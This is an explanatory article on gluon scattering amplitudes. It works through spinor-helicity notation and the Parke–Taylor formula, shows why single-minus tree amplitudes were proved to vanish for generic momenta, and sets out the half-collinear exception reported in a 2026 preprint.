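# Why single-minus gluon tree amplitudes were thought to vanish, and the half-collinear regime where they do not

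## What is a single-minus gluon tree amplitude?

A single-minus gluon tree amplitude is the leading approximation to the quantum amplitude for a process in which one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity. For decades physicists took this amplitude to be zero whenever four or more gluons are involved. In the February 2026 preprint *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues showed that it is nonzero on a special set of momenta called the half-collinear regime. This regime exists in a spacetime with two time directions but not in ours.

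According to *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the preprint, physicists had largely set single-minus tree amplitudes aside because of textbook arguments that they vanish, but those arguments assume generic momenta, meaning directions and energies in no special alignment. Both the arguments and the exception require some notation, most of it for describing massless particles.

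### Gluons, amplitudes and diagrams

Gluons are the massless particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Yang–Mills theory, a generalisation of electromagnetism, describes them. Photons have no electric charge and so do not act directly on each other, but gluons carry the charge of their own force, called colour, so they scatter off each other even with no quarks present. Nobody sees this scattering in isolation, because the quarks and gluons that enter a collision are inside protons or similar particles, and the collision produces jets, which are narrow sprays of composite particles (Dixon, 2011, *Scattering amplitudes*). Theorists still need amplitudes for quarks and gluons to calculate jet production rates at colliders.

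A scattering amplitude is a complex number that depends on the momentum and spin state of every incoming and outgoing particle. Its squared magnitude gives the probability of the process. Physicists usually compute it as a sum over Feynman diagrams. Each diagram shows one way the process can happen, with lines for particles and vertices where the lines meet. It stands for a product of factors, one for each vertex and one for each internal line. The factor for an internal line is the propagator $1/p^2$, where $p$ is the momentum along that line. Yang–Mills theory has one vertex that joins three gluons and another that joins four.

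Diagrams without closed loops are called trees, and their sum is the tree amplitude. Each loop requires an integral over the momentum that runs around it and brings extra powers of the coupling constant, which measures the strength of the force. The tree amplitude therefore dominates when the coupling is small.

Computing a tree amplitude takes algebra but no integrals, and the algebra grows quickly with the number of gluons. Elvang and Huang's *Scattering Amplitudes* (2013) counts 4 diagrams for two gluons scattering into two, 25 for two into three, and 220 for two into four. *The four-dimensional on-shell three-point amplitude in spinor-helicity formalism and BCFW recursion relations* (2017) gives 2,485 diagrams for seven gluons in total and 10,525,900 for ten. The expression for each diagram also gets longer as gluons are added.

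### Colour ordering

Part of the complexity is bookkeeping about colour, and one can separate it off at the start. For the gauge group SU($N$) a gluon has one of $N^2-1$ colour labels (eight for the real strong force, where $N=3$), and to each label $a$ belongs an $N\times N$ matrix $T^a$. The colour factor of any gluon tree diagram reduces to traces of products of these matrices, so the full amplitude takes the form

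$$\mathcal{A}_n^{\text{full}} = g^{n-2}\sum_{\sigma}\operatorname{Tr}\left(T^{a_{\sigma(1)}}T^{a_{\sigma(2)}}\cdots T^{a_{\sigma(n)}}\right)A_n(\sigma(1),\ldots,\sigma(n)),$$

where $g$ is the coupling constant and the sum runs over the $(n-1)!$ different cyclic orders of the gluons. The coefficient $A_n(1,2,\ldots,n)$ is the colour-ordered amplitude. It depends on momenta and helicities alone. Badger, Henn and colleagues (2023), in *Scattering Amplitudes in Quantum Field Theory*, show that each such coefficient is gauge invariant by itself, which means that it does not depend on the arbitrary choices that enter a calculation.

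The diagrams for a given colour order are those that one can draw in the plane with the outer legs in that order and no lines crossing. For six gluons there are 38 such diagrams, compared with 220 for the full amplitude. Each internal line carries the sum of the momenta of consecutive gluons, so a colour-ordered amplitude can diverge only where the square of such a sum goes to zero.

Colour-ordered amplitudes also satisfy relations among themselves. Rotating the labels cyclically changes nothing. Reversing their order multiplies the amplitude by $(-1)^n$. If one gluon moves through every position among the others, the resulting amplitudes add up to zero:

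$$A_n(1,2,3,\ldots,n)+A_n(2,1,3,\ldots,n)+\cdots+A_n(2,3,\ldots,1,n)=0.$$

This last relation, U(1) decoupling, holds because a gluon whose colour matrix is proportional to the identity matrix would behave like a photon and not interact with the other gluons. Four gluons have six cyclic orders, and so six colour-ordered amplitudes. Reversal leaves three of these independent, and U(1) decoupling leaves two. Anyone who guesses a formula for a colour-ordered amplitude can test it against these relations, as Guevara and his co-authors did. From here on, "amplitude" means the colour-ordered amplitude.

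### Helicity and the all-outgoing convention

Helicity is the projection of a particle's spin onto its direction of motion. A gluon has spin one, and its helicity is either $+1$ or $-1$. These two values correspond to the two circular polarisations of light. Since no observer can overtake a massless particle and see it move the other way, all observers agree on its helicity.

Treating every gluon as outgoing is convenient because a single formula then covers many physical processes. An incoming gluon of momentum $p$ enters the formula as an outgoing one of momentum $-p$, and momentum conservation becomes $p_1+p_2+\cdots+p_n=0$. The incoming gluon's helicity label also changes sign because, as Dixon points out, its momentum reverses while its spin stays the same. For example, if two of the plus gluons in a single-minus amplitude are incoming, they physically have negative helicity, so the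 amplitude describes two minus gluons that collide and produce one minus gluon and $n-3$ plus gluons.

Elvang and Huang use the same reasoning to explain the term "maximally helicity violating" (MHV). If two minus gluons collided and only plus gluons came out, every outgoing helicity would be opposite to the incoming ones. In the all-outgoing convention, that is the amplitude with all labels plus. The single-minus amplitude is the next most extreme case. On the textbook account, neither process occurs at tree level, so the amplitude with two minus labels is called MHV because it changes helicity as much as a tree amplitude can.

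### Momenta as products of spinors

The usual four components of a momentum make a poor set of variables for massless particles, because they must satisfy the constraint $p^2=0$. There is a way to build the constraint in. Write $E$ for the energy and $p_x$, $p_y$, $p_z$ for the momentum along the three axes of space, and arrange the four numbers in a matrix,

$$p=\begin{pmatrix}E+p_z & p_x-ip_y\\ p_x+ip_y & E-p_z\end{pmatrix},$$

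whose determinant $E^2-p_x^2-p_y^2-p_z^2$ is the mass squared. For a massless particle the determinant vanishes, and a nonzero $2\times2$ matrix with zero determinant is always the product of a column and a row:

$$p_{\alpha\dot\alpha}=\lambda_\alpha\tilde\lambda_{\dot\alpha}.$$

The two-component vectors $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ are spinors. For a real momentum in our spacetime, $\tilde\lambda$ is the complex conjugate of $\lambda$, up to a sign. For complex momenta, or in a spacetime with two time directions, $\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ are independent.

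From the spinors of two gluons $i$ and $j$ one forms two antisymmetric products, the angle bracket and the square bracket:

$$\langle ij\rangle=\lambda_i^1\lambda_j^2-\lambda_i^2\lambda_j^1,\qquad [ij]=\tilde\lambda_i^1\tilde\lambda_j^2-\tilde\lambda_i^2\tilde\lambda_j^1.$$

An angle bracket is zero exactly when $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are proportional, and a square bracket when $\tilde\lambda_i$ and $\tilde\lambda_j$ are. Their product is the squared sum of the momenta,

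$$(p_i+p_j)^2=2\,p_i\cdot p_j=\langle ij\rangle[ij].$$

For example, two gluons of energy $E$ moving in opposite directions along the third axis have spinors $\lambda_1=(\sqrt{2E},0)$ and $\lambda_2=(0,\sqrt{2E})$. Both brackets equal $2E$, and their product, $4E^2$, is the square of the total energy, as it should be. Guevara and colleagues write the product as above. Badger and colleagues and a follow-up to the preprint, *$\mathcal{N}=4$ single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (2026), use a different sign convention, $\langle ij\rangle[ji]$, which reverses the sign of one bracket and has no physical effect.

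The angle bracket has a simple geometrical meaning. Multiplying $\lambda$ by a number and dividing $\tilde\lambda$ by the same number leaves the momentum unchanged, so the preprint normalises $\lambda_i$ to $(1,z_i)$. Then $\langle ij\rangle$ is $z_i-z_j$, up to a sign. For a real momentum in our spacetime with polar angle $\theta$ and azimuth $\phi$, $z=\tan(\theta/2)\,e^{i\phi}$, which depends on the gluon's direction but does not depend on its energy. In this normalisation, a small angle bracket between two such gluons means that they travel in nearly the same direction.

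### Polarisation vectors and their reference spinors

Besides its momentum, each external gluon contributes a polarisation vector $\epsilon$, a four-vector that describes how its field oscillates and satisfies $\epsilon\cdot p=0$. In spinor form the two helicities have

$$\epsilon_k^+=\sqrt2\,\frac{\lambda_r\tilde\lambda_k}{\langle rk\rangle},\qquad \epsilon_j^-=\sqrt2\,\frac{\lambda_j\tilde\lambda_r}{[rj]}.$$

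The spinors $\lambda_r$ and $\tilde\lambda_r$ belong to no particle in the process. They are reference spinors, and whoever does the calculation picks them.

To see why the choice is free, replace $\lambda_r$ in $\epsilon_k^+$ by some other spinor $\lambda_{r'}$. Spinors have two components, so as long as $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_k$ are not proportional one can write $\lambda_{r'}=a\lambda_r+b\lambda_k$ for some numbers $a$ and $b$. The denominator becomes $\langle r'k\rangle=a\langle rk\rangle$, because $\langle kk\rangle=0$, and the polarisation vector becomes

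$$\sqrt2\,\frac{(a\lambda_r+b\lambda_k)\tilde\lambda_k}{a\langle rk\rangle}=\epsilon_k^+ +\frac{\sqrt2\,b}{a\langle rk\rangle}\,p_k.$$

The new vector differs from the old one by a multiple of the gluon's momentum, so gauge invariance ensures that the amplitude does not change. Individual diagrams do change, so, as Elvang and Huang warn, each gluon must keep the same reference spinor in all diagrams. Different gluons may have different reference spinors. *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* recommends giving all gluons of one helicity the same reference momentum, chosen to be the momentum of a gluon of the opposite helicity, because many terms then vanish.

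The only restriction is that the reference spinor must not be proportional to $\lambda_k$, since $\langle rk\rangle$ would then be zero and the polarisation vector infinite (in the derivation above, $a$ would vanish). This is easy to satisfy for generic momenta, but the February result depends on momenta for which it is not easy.

### How scaling records helicity

The freedom to rescale spinors also provides a check on any formula. Replacing $\lambda$ with $t\lambda$ and $\tilde\lambda$ with $\tilde\lambda/t$ for one gluon leaves its momentum unchanged but multiplies its polarisation vector by $t^{-2h}$, where $h$ is the helicity, as *From Feynman diagrams to the amplituhedron* (2024) sets out. In $\epsilon_k^+$ above, the numerator and denominator each contribute $t^{-1}$, which gives $t^{-2}$; the same count for $\epsilon_j^-$ gives $t^{2}$. Vertices and propagators depend only on the momenta,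 so they do not scale. The amplitude therefore scales as $t^{-2h}$ in each gluon, and a correct expression for a single-minus amplitude must scale as $t^2$ in the minus gluon and as $t^{-2}$ in every plus gluon.

For three gluons this requirement nearly fixes the answer. Three massless momenta that add up to zero satisfy $(p_1+p_2)^2=p_3^2=0$, so $\langle1\,2\rangle[1\,2]=0$, and likewise for the other pairs. Momentum conservation then forces either all three angle brackets or all three square brackets to vanish. Suppose that the angle brackets vanish. The only combination of square brackets with the right scaling for one minus gluon is, up to a constant,

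$$A_3(1^-,2^+,3^+)\propto\frac{[2\,3]^3}{[1\,2]\,[3\,1]}.$$

In the opposite case, scaling alone would permit $\langle1\,2\rangle\langle3\,1\rangle/\langle2\,3\rangle^3$. Elvang and Huang rule out such expressions by dimensional analysis. A three-gluon amplitude must have the dimension of one power of momentum, as the first formula does. The second would require an interaction with momentum in the denominator, and Yang–Mills theory has no such interaction.

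Textbooks already include a nonzero single-minus amplitude, the one for three gluons. It has no direct physical use, because for real momenta in our spacetime the angle and square brackets are complex conjugates and vanish together. Theorists evaluate it at complex momenta and use it to build larger amplitudes. At these momenta, all the angle brackets are zero but the square brackets can be nonzero. The same condition defines the half-collinear regime for any number of gluons.

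### The Parke–Taylor formula and the pattern of zeros

With two minus gluons the situation is entirely different. Until the mid-1980s the state of the art was the tree amplitude for five gluons, with results that, as Badger and colleagues recall, ran to pages. In 1986 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and Frits Berends and Walter Giele later proved it. If gluons $i$ and $j$ have negative helicity and the rest positive, then, up to a conventional factor,

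$$A_n(1^+,\ldots,i^-,\ldots,j^-,\ldots,n^+)=\frac{\langle ij\rangle^4}{\langle1\,2\rangle\langle2\,3\rangle\cdots\langle n\,1\rangle}.$$

For six gluons, this one term, with the labels permuted for the different colour orders, replaces the 220 diagrams. It also has the correct scaling. Each gluon appears twice in the denominator, which gives $t^{-2}$ for a plus gluon, while a minus gluon has a further $t^4$ from the numerator, for a total of $t^2$.

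When four gluons scatter and gluons 1 and 2 have negative helicity, the squared magnitude of the amplitude is $(s_{12}/s_{23})^2$, where $s_{ij}=(p_i+p_j)^2$ can be measured. This follows because $|\langle ij\rangle|^2=|s_{ij}|$ in our spacetime, and momentum conservation gives $s_{34}=s_{12}$ and $s_{41}=s_{23}$.

The denominator contains only brackets between neighbours, in line with the rule for colour-ordered amplitudes. When two neighbouring gluons become parallel, the amplitude grows as $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is their squared total momentum, although the propagator in the diagrams grows as $1/s$. Dixon attributes the difference to angular momentum. Two parallel gluons have a total helicity of $2$, $0$ or $-2$, while the single gluon they would merge into has $1$ or $-1$, and this mismatch of at least one unit weakens the singularity. A bracket is in effect a square root of $s$ with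 a phase, so a bracket in the denominator gives the $1/\sqrt{s}$ growth.

The tree amplitudes with the fewest minus gluons, as physicists understood them before February 2026, are these:

| Minus-helicity gluons | Usual name | Tree amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | All-plus | Zero |
| One | Single-minus | Zero for generic momenta, except at three gluons |
| Two | MHV | Parke–Taylor formula |

Reversing every helicity exchanges angle and square brackets, so the same pattern holds with plus and minus swapped. Papers often left out the words "for generic momenta" in the middle row, and some still do. *Gravitational scattering amplitudes in collinear and high-energy limits* (October 2026) introduces the Parke–Taylor formula as the first non-vanishing one, after helicity configurations that "vanish identically". *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory*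 (Miller, 2026) has a similar table with the entry "0 (except 3-pt)" for one minus gluon, but a footnote adds that, according to the recent work, the amplitude is nonzero on a restricted set of momenta in a spacetime with two time directions.

All of this applies only at tree level. *String-Based Perturbative Methods for Gauge Theories* notes that the all-plus and single-minus amplitudes are nonzero at one loop.

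## Why did physicists conclude that these amplitudes are zero?

Physicists had several proofs that the single-minus tree amplitude vanishes for four or more gluons. The quickest relies on counting the powers of momentum in a Feynman diagram. An older one uses a symmetry between gluons and hypothetical particles of spin ½. Adding up all the diagrams in closed form also shows that the sum lacks a pole that a nonzero amplitude would need. Each proof requires certain angle brackets to be nonzero, a condition that generic momenta satisfy and that most textbooks left unstated.

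### Counting momenta

The quickest proof needs only the numerators of the diagrams. Suppose three gluons with polarisation vectors $\epsilon_a$, $\epsilon_b$, $\epsilon_c$ and outgoing momenta $p_a$, $p_b$, $p_c$ meet at a vertex. In a colour-ordered diagram the vertex contributes, up to a constant,

$$(\epsilon_a\cdot\epsilon_b)\,(p_a-p_b)\cdot\epsilon_c+(\epsilon_b\cdot\epsilon_c)\,(p_b-p_c)\cdot\epsilon_a+(\epsilon_c\cdot\epsilon_a)\,(p_c-p_a)\cdot\epsilon_b .$$

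Each term in the three-gluon vertex contains exactly one momentum. The four-gluon vertex contains products of polarisation vectors and no momentum. If a leg is an internal line, the vector arriving along it from the rest of the diagram replaces the polarisation vector.

A tree with $n$ external gluons and only three-gluon vertices has $n-2$ vertices, because three gluons need one vertex and each further gluon adds one. Each of these vertices contributes one power of momentum to the numerator. A four-gluon vertex contributes none and replaces two three-gluon vertices, so it lowers the total by two. The numerator of any tree diagram therefore has at most $n-2$ powers of momentum. Elvang and Huang confirm this count by dimensional analysis. An $n$-gluon amplitude has the dimension of momentum to the power $4-n$, and $n-3$ propagators contribute $-2(n-3)$, so the numerator must contribute $n-2$.

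The numerator is also linear in each of the $n$ polarisation vectors. Because it is a scalar, every vector in it must be dotted with another. Even if each of the $n-2$ momenta pairs with a polarisation vector, two polarisation vectors remain, and they can only pair with each other. Every term in every tree diagram therefore contains at least one factor $\epsilon_i\cdot\epsilon_j$, so the amplitude vanishes if all these products vanish.

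The reference spinors make this possible. The dot product of two momenta is half the product of their angle and square brackets, and the same rule holds for any two vectors that are products of spinors. Let $r_k$ label the reference spinor of plus gluon $k$, and $r$ that of the minus gluon, which is gluon 1. Then

$$\epsilon_j^+\cdot\epsilon_k^+=\frac{\langle r_j\,r_k\rangle[jk]}{\langle r_j\,j\rangle\langle r_k\,k\rangle},\qquad
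\epsilon_1^-\cdot\epsilon_k^+=\frac{\langle 1\,r_k\rangle[r\,k]}{[r\,1]\,\langle r_k\,k\rangle}.$$

Now choose $\lambda_1$, the spinor of the minus gluon, as the reference spinor of every plus gluon. Both numerators then contain $\langle1\,1\rangle$, which is zero. The polarisation vectors themselves show why:

$$\epsilon_1^-=\sqrt2\,\frac{\lambda_1\tilde\lambda_r}{[r1]},\qquad \epsilon_k^+=\sqrt2\,\frac{\lambda_1\tilde\lambda_k}{\langle1k\rangle}.$$

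All $n$ polarization vectors have the same first factor, $\lambda_1$, and two vectors that share a spinor are always orthogonal. This does not depend on the spinor $\tilde\lambda_r$, so the sources choose it differently. *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* takes it from gluon $n$ and *String-Based Perturbative Methods for Gauge Theories* takes it from gluon 2, while Guevara and colleagues leave it arbitrary.

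For four gluons one can check every term. The amplitude $A_4(1^-,2^+,3^+,4^+)$ has three colour-ordered diagrams. In one of them, gluons 1 and 2 join to an internal line that leads to gluons 3 and 4. Up to a constant, this diagram equals $X\cdot Y/s_{12}$, with

$$X=(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_2)(p_1-p_2)+2(\epsilon_1\cdot p_2)\,\epsilon_2-2(\epsilon_2\cdot p_1)\,\epsilon_1,$$
$$Y=(\epsilon_3\cdot\epsilon_4)(p_3-p_4)+2(\epsilon_3\cdot p_4)\,\epsilon_4-2(\epsilon_4\cdot p_3)\,\epsilon_3 .$$

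The first term of $X$ and the first term of $Y$ vanish at once, because each contains a product of polarisation vectors. What remains is

$$X\cdot Y=4(\epsilon_1\cdot p_2)(\epsilon_3\cdot p_4)(\epsilon_2\cdot\epsilon_4)-4(\epsilon_1\cdot p_2)(\epsilon_4\cdot p_3)(\epsilon_2\cdot\epsilon_3)$$
$$\qquad-4(\epsilon_2\cdot p_1)(\epsilon_3\cdot p_4)(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_4)+4(\epsilon_2\cdot p_1)(\epsilon_4\cdot p_3)(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_3).$$

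Each term has two momenta, the most that the count allows for $n=4$, and one product of polarisation vectors, so each is zero. The diagram in which gluons 2 and 3 join has the same form with every label moved on by one and $s_{23}$ in the denominator. The diagram with the four-gluon vertex is proportional to

$$2(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_3)(\epsilon_2\cdot\epsilon_4)-(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_2)(\epsilon_3\cdot\epsilon_4)-(\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_4)(\epsilon_2\cdot\epsilon_3),$$

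which vanishes too. All three diagrams are zero separately, before anyone adds them.

The proof assumes that no denominator is zero. The polarisation vector of plus gluon $k$ contains $1/\langle1k\rangle$, so the choice of $\lambda_1$ is valid only if $\langle1k\rangle\neq0$ for every $k$. The propagators $1/s_{12}$ and $1/s_{23}$ must also be finite.

The all-plus amplitude vanishes by the same count, using one reference spinor for all the gluons. This spinor cannot be the spinor of any gluon in the process.

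With two minus gluons, this method no longer makes every term vanish. In their 1991 review, *Multi-Parton Amplitudes in Gauge Theories*, Mangano and Parke compute $A_4(1^-,2^-,3^+,4^+)$ with gluon 3 as the reference for both minus gluons and gluon 2 as the reference for both plus gluons. The only nonzero product of polarisation vectors is then $\epsilon_1\cdot\epsilon_4$, and only one diagram contributes, which gives the Parke–Taylor formula. That diagram has the propagator $1/s_{12}$, but the formula also has a pole at $s_{23}=0$. This pole comes from the denominators of the polarisation vectors, and Mangano and Parke remark that it signals a gauge choice that is singular there. Users of the method therefore knew that a convenient choice of reference spinors can break down at special momenta.

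The argument does not apply to loop diagrams because they have more vertices. A one-loop diagram with $n$ legs can have $n$ three-gluon vertices, as *String-Based Perturbative Methods for Gauge Theories* points out, so there are enough momenta to contract with all the polarisation vectors.

### A symmetry between gluons and gluinos

Supersymmetry relates particles of different spin. In the simplest supersymmetric version of Yang–Mills theory, each gluon has a massless partner of spin ½, the gluino, which carries the same colour charges. Nobody has observed a gluino, but the proof does not depend on gluinos existing, because they do not affect tree amplitudes whose external particles are all gluons. Gluinos are fermions, and a fermion line in a diagram either runs from one external leg to another or closes into a loop. A tree diagram with only external gluons can contain neither, so the diagrams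 are the same with or without gluinos. Whatever supersymmetry implies for these amplitudes therefore also holds in ordinary Yang–Mills theory.

The implication takes the form of a Ward identity, which is a relation between amplitudes that follows from a symmetry. Let $g_i^\pm$ and $\Lambda_i^\pm$ be the operators that create a gluon and a gluino with momentum $p_i$ and the indicated helicity. The supersymmetry charge $Q$ turns one into the other:

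$$[Q,g_i^\pm]=\mp\Gamma_i^\pm\,\Lambda_i^\pm,\qquad [Q,\Lambda_i^\pm]=\mp\Gamma_i^\mp\,g_i^\pm,$$

with

$$\Gamma_i^+=\theta\,[q\,i],\qquad \Gamma_i^-=\theta\,\langle q\,i\rangle .$$

Here $\theta$ is an anticommuting number that drops out at the end, and $q$ labels the spinors of an arbitrary massless momentum. Together, $\theta$ and $q$ specify the supersymmetry transformation, and they can be chosen freely, like a reference spinor.

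Since $Q$ gives zero when it acts on the vacuum, the vacuum expectation value of its commutator with any string of operators is zero. The commutator acts on the operators one at a time, like the derivative of a product, so a single string produces a sum of amplitudes that must add up to zero. To reach the single-minus amplitude, start with a string that has one gluino in place of a plus gluon, $g_1^-\Lambda_2^+g_3^+\cdots g_n^+$. The result is

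$$0=\langle q1\rangle\,A_n(\Lambda_1^-,\Lambda_2^+,g_3^+,\ldots,g_n^+)-\langle q2\rangle\,A_n(g_1^-,g_2^+,g_3^+,\ldots,g_n^+)+\cdots$$

The dots stand for terms in which $Q$ has turned one of the gluons $3,\ldots,n$ into a gluino. Each of these terms has two gluinos of positive helicity. A massless fermion keeps its helicity when it emits or absorbs a gluon, so in the all-outgoing convention the two ends of a fermion line have opposite helicity labels. These terms are therefore zero, and only the two terms written out remain.

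The spinor of $q$ is still free. Setting it equal to $\lambda_1$ makes $\langle q1\rangle$ vanish and removes the gluino amplitude, which leaves

$$\langle1\,2\rangle\,A_n(g_1^-,g_2^+,\ldots,g_n^+)=0 .$$

Dividing by $\langle1\,2\rangle$ gives $A_n=0$. Setting the spinor equal to $\lambda_2$ instead shows that the amplitude with two gluinos vanishes. The division is valid only if $\langle1\,2\rangle\neq0$. The same argument works with any other plus gluon $k$ in place of gluon 2, so supersymmetry implies only that $\langle1\,k\rangle A_n=0$ for every $k$.

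This proof does not involve polarisation vectors, so it does not depend on a clever choice of gauge. It is also broader than the counting argument. The identities hold at every order in the number of loops if the theory is supersymmetric, as *Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* notes, whereas ordinary Yang–Mills theory inherits them only at tree level. They also give correct answers where the answer is not zero. For two minus gluons, the same procedure gives

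$$A_n(g_1^-,g_2^-,g_3^+,\ldots,g_n^+)=\frac{\langle12\rangle}{\langle13\rangle}\,A_n(g_1^-,\Lambda_2^-,\Lambda_3^+,g_4^+,\ldots,g_n^+),$$

and Mangano and Parke use this relation to obtain the five-gluon amplitude from one with a quark, an antiquark and three gluons, which takes less work to compute. (Once the colour factors are gone, a quark pair and a gluino pair next to each other in the colour order give the same amplitude.)

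The general theorem also originated in work on supersymmetry. According to Mangano and Parke, Bryce DeWitt had already proved the case of two particles scattering into two in 1967, for both Yang–Mills theory and gravity. In 1977 Marcus Grisaru, Hugh Pendleton and Peter van Nieuwenhuizen derived the supersymmetry identities for supersymmetric theories and showed that they constrain helicity amplitudes in this way. In 1985 Parke and Taylor pointed out that the identities are equally useful for ordinary gluons, because the tree diagrams are the same, and proposed using them to calculate multi-gluon processes. They used a larger supersymmetry that also includes scalar partners, but the simplest version is enough to prove the theorem. The counting proof in its present form came after the 1977 work, because it needs polarisation vectors with a free reference spinor, which date from the mid-1980s.

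### Currents with one leg off shell

In the counting proof, a special choice of reference spinors makes every diagram vanish. Berends and Giele instead kept the reference spinor general and calculated the sum of all the diagrams. They introduced this method in the late 1980s, and one of its first results was a proof of the Parke–Taylor formula.

The method uses Berends–Giele currents. The current $J(1,\ldots,n)$ is the sum of all colour-ordered tree diagrams with $n$ external gluons and one extra leg, which carries the total momentum $P=p_1+\cdots+p_n$. The extra leg is "off shell", meaning that $P^2$ need not be zero as it would be for a real gluon, and the current includes its propagator $1/P^2$. Inside each diagram, the extra leg ends at a vertex, and every other line at that vertex leads to a smaller group of neighbouring gluons. The sum of all possible subdiagrams for such a group is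 again a current, so one can compute currents for many gluons from currents for fewer, without listing every diagram. To get an amplitude from a current, one multiplies by $P^2$ to remove the last propagator, contracts with the polarisation of the last gluon, and lets $P^2$ go to zero.

Miller presents the calculation for single-minus amplitudes in a gauge where the gluon's two helicities are separate scalar fields. Here, gluons $1$ to $n$ have plus helicity and an extra gluon, $m$, has minus helicity, so the amplitude has $n+1$ gluons.

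In this gauge, only one kind of vertex contributes to single-minus trees. Every vertex has at least one minus leg, and every internal line connects a minus leg of one vertex to a plus leg of another. A tree with $V$ vertices has $V-1$ internal lines, which use up $V-1$ minus legs. At least one minus leg is therefore external, and exactly one is external only if every vertex has two plus legs and one minus leg. The theory with only this plus-plus-minus vertex is called self-dual Yang–Mills theory, and its single-minus tree amplitudes are the same as those of the full theory. Because every tree has at least one external minus leg, there are no all-plus trees in this gauge, and the all-plus amplitude is zero.

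Let $\alpha$ be a reference spinor common to all the gluons. With constants and powers of the coupling left out, the recursion is

$$P^2\,J(1,\ldots,n)=\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\ \sum_{a\le j<b}\langle\alpha a\rangle[ab]\langle\alpha b\rangle\;J(1,\ldots,j)\,J(j+1,\ldots,n),$$

and it starts from $J(i)=1/\langle\alpha i\rangle^2$, the polarisation factor of a single gluon. For two gluons the right-hand side is $[12]/(\langle\alpha1\rangle\langle\alpha2\rangle)$. Since $P^2=\langle12\rangle[12]$, the square bracket cancels:

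$$J(1,2)=\frac{1}{\langle\alpha1\rangle\langle12\rangle\langle\alpha2\rangle}.$$

For three gluons there are two diagrams, because the group splits either as 1 and 23 or as 12 and 3:

$$P^2J(1,2,3)=\frac{[12]\langle\alpha2\rangle+[13]\langle\alpha3\rangle}{\langle\alpha1\rangle\langle\alpha2\rangle\langle23\rangle\langle\alpha3\rangle}+\frac{[13]\langle\alpha1\rangle+[23]\langle\alpha2\rangle}{\langle\alpha1\rangle\langle12\rangle\langle\alpha2\rangle\langle\alpha3\rangle}.$$

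Neither term is zero in general. Over a common denominator, and with the identity $\langle12\rangle\langle\alpha3\rangle+\langle23\rangle\langle\alpha1\rangle=\langle13\rangle\langle\alpha2\rangle$, which holds for any four two-component spinors, the sum becomes

$$P^2J(1,2,3)=\frac{\langle12\rangle[12]+\langle13\rangle[13]+\langle23\rangle[23]}{\langle\alpha1\rangle\langle12\rangle\langle23\rangle\langle\alpha3\rangle}=\frac{P^2}{\langle\alpha1\rangle\langle12\rangle\langle23\rangle\langle\alpha3\rangle}.$$

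Apart from the polarisation factor $\langle\alpha m\rangle^2$, the left-hand side is the four-gluon amplitude. When gluon $m$ is on shell, $P^2=0$, and the two diagrams cancel.

The pattern continues for any number of gluons:

$$J(1,\ldots,n)=\frac{1}{\langle\alpha1\rangle\,\langle12\rangle\langle23\rangle\cdots\langle n-1,n\rangle\,\langle\alpha n\rangle}.$$

Substituting this formula into the recursion proves it. The product of the two smaller currents equals the full expression times $\langle j,j+1\rangle/(\langle\alpha j\rangle\langle\alpha,j+1\rangle)$, since splitting the chain at $j$ removes one bracket and adds two. For each pair $a<b$, the recursion sums these factors over every $j$ at which a split separates $a$ from $b$. With the spinors normalised to $\lambda_j=(1,z_j)$ and $\alpha=(0,1)$, each factor is $z_{j+1}-z_j$, and the sum from $j=a$ to $b-1$ telescopes to $z_b-z_a$. For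 general spinors the same sum is $\langle ab\rangle/(\langle\alpha a\rangle\langle\alpha b\rangle)$. The right-hand side then reduces to the sum of $\langle ab\rangle[ab]$ over all pairs, which is $P^2$, as the recursion requires.

The current resembles the Parke–Taylor formula. It has poles where an angle bracket between neighbours vanishes, but it has no factor $1/P^2$, although every diagram in the sum contains one. Turning the current into an amplitude therefore gives

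$$A_{n+1}(1^+,\ldots,n^+,m^-)\ \propto\ \langle\alpha m\rangle^2\,P^2\,J(1,\ldots,n)\ \longrightarrow\ 0\quad\text{as }P^2\to0 .$$

The formula also shows why three gluons are an exception. For $n=2$, the factor $P^2=\langle12\rangle[12]$ goes to zero because $\langle12\rangle$ does, but the current has $\langle12\rangle$ in its denominator. The two cancel, leaving $[12]/(\langle\alpha1\rangle\langle\alpha2\rangle)$, which momentum conservation turns into the three-gluon amplitude of the previous section. For more gluons, Miller's conclusion requires the current to stay finite as $P^2$ goes to zero, so the brackets $\langle j,j+1\rangle$ between neighbouring plus gluons must not vanish.

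Miller adds that setting $\alpha$ equal to the spinor of the minus gluon gives the zero faster, since $\langle\alpha m\rangle^2$ then vanishes. This is the same reference choice as in the counting argument. The longer calculation shows that the zero does not depend on that choice. For a general $\alpha$, the individual diagrams are nonzero but cancel in the sum.

*Calculating Scattering Amplitudes Efficiently* uses the original version of the currents, which are four-vectors and work in the full theory. There too the all-plus current has no pole in $P^2$. The lectures also give the current for one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons, which does have this pole. If the last gluon has negative helicity, the coefficient of the pole is the Parke–Taylor formula. So the same method that gives zero for one minus gluon gives the correct nonzero amplitude for two.

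### Induction and twistor space

Later methods led to the same conclusion. In 2005 Ruth Britto, Freddy Cachazo, Bo Feng and Edward Witten published a recursion relation that expresses a tree amplitude as a sum of products of two smaller amplitudes, evaluated at complex momenta. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) applies it to the single-minus case. Every term in the recursion contains a smaller all-plus or single-minus amplitude, or a three-gluon amplitude whose helicities the momenta do not allow. If the smaller amplitudes vanish, so does the larger one, and the result follows by induction. The induction keeps any condition assumed at its starting point, so the proof still applies only to generic momenta.

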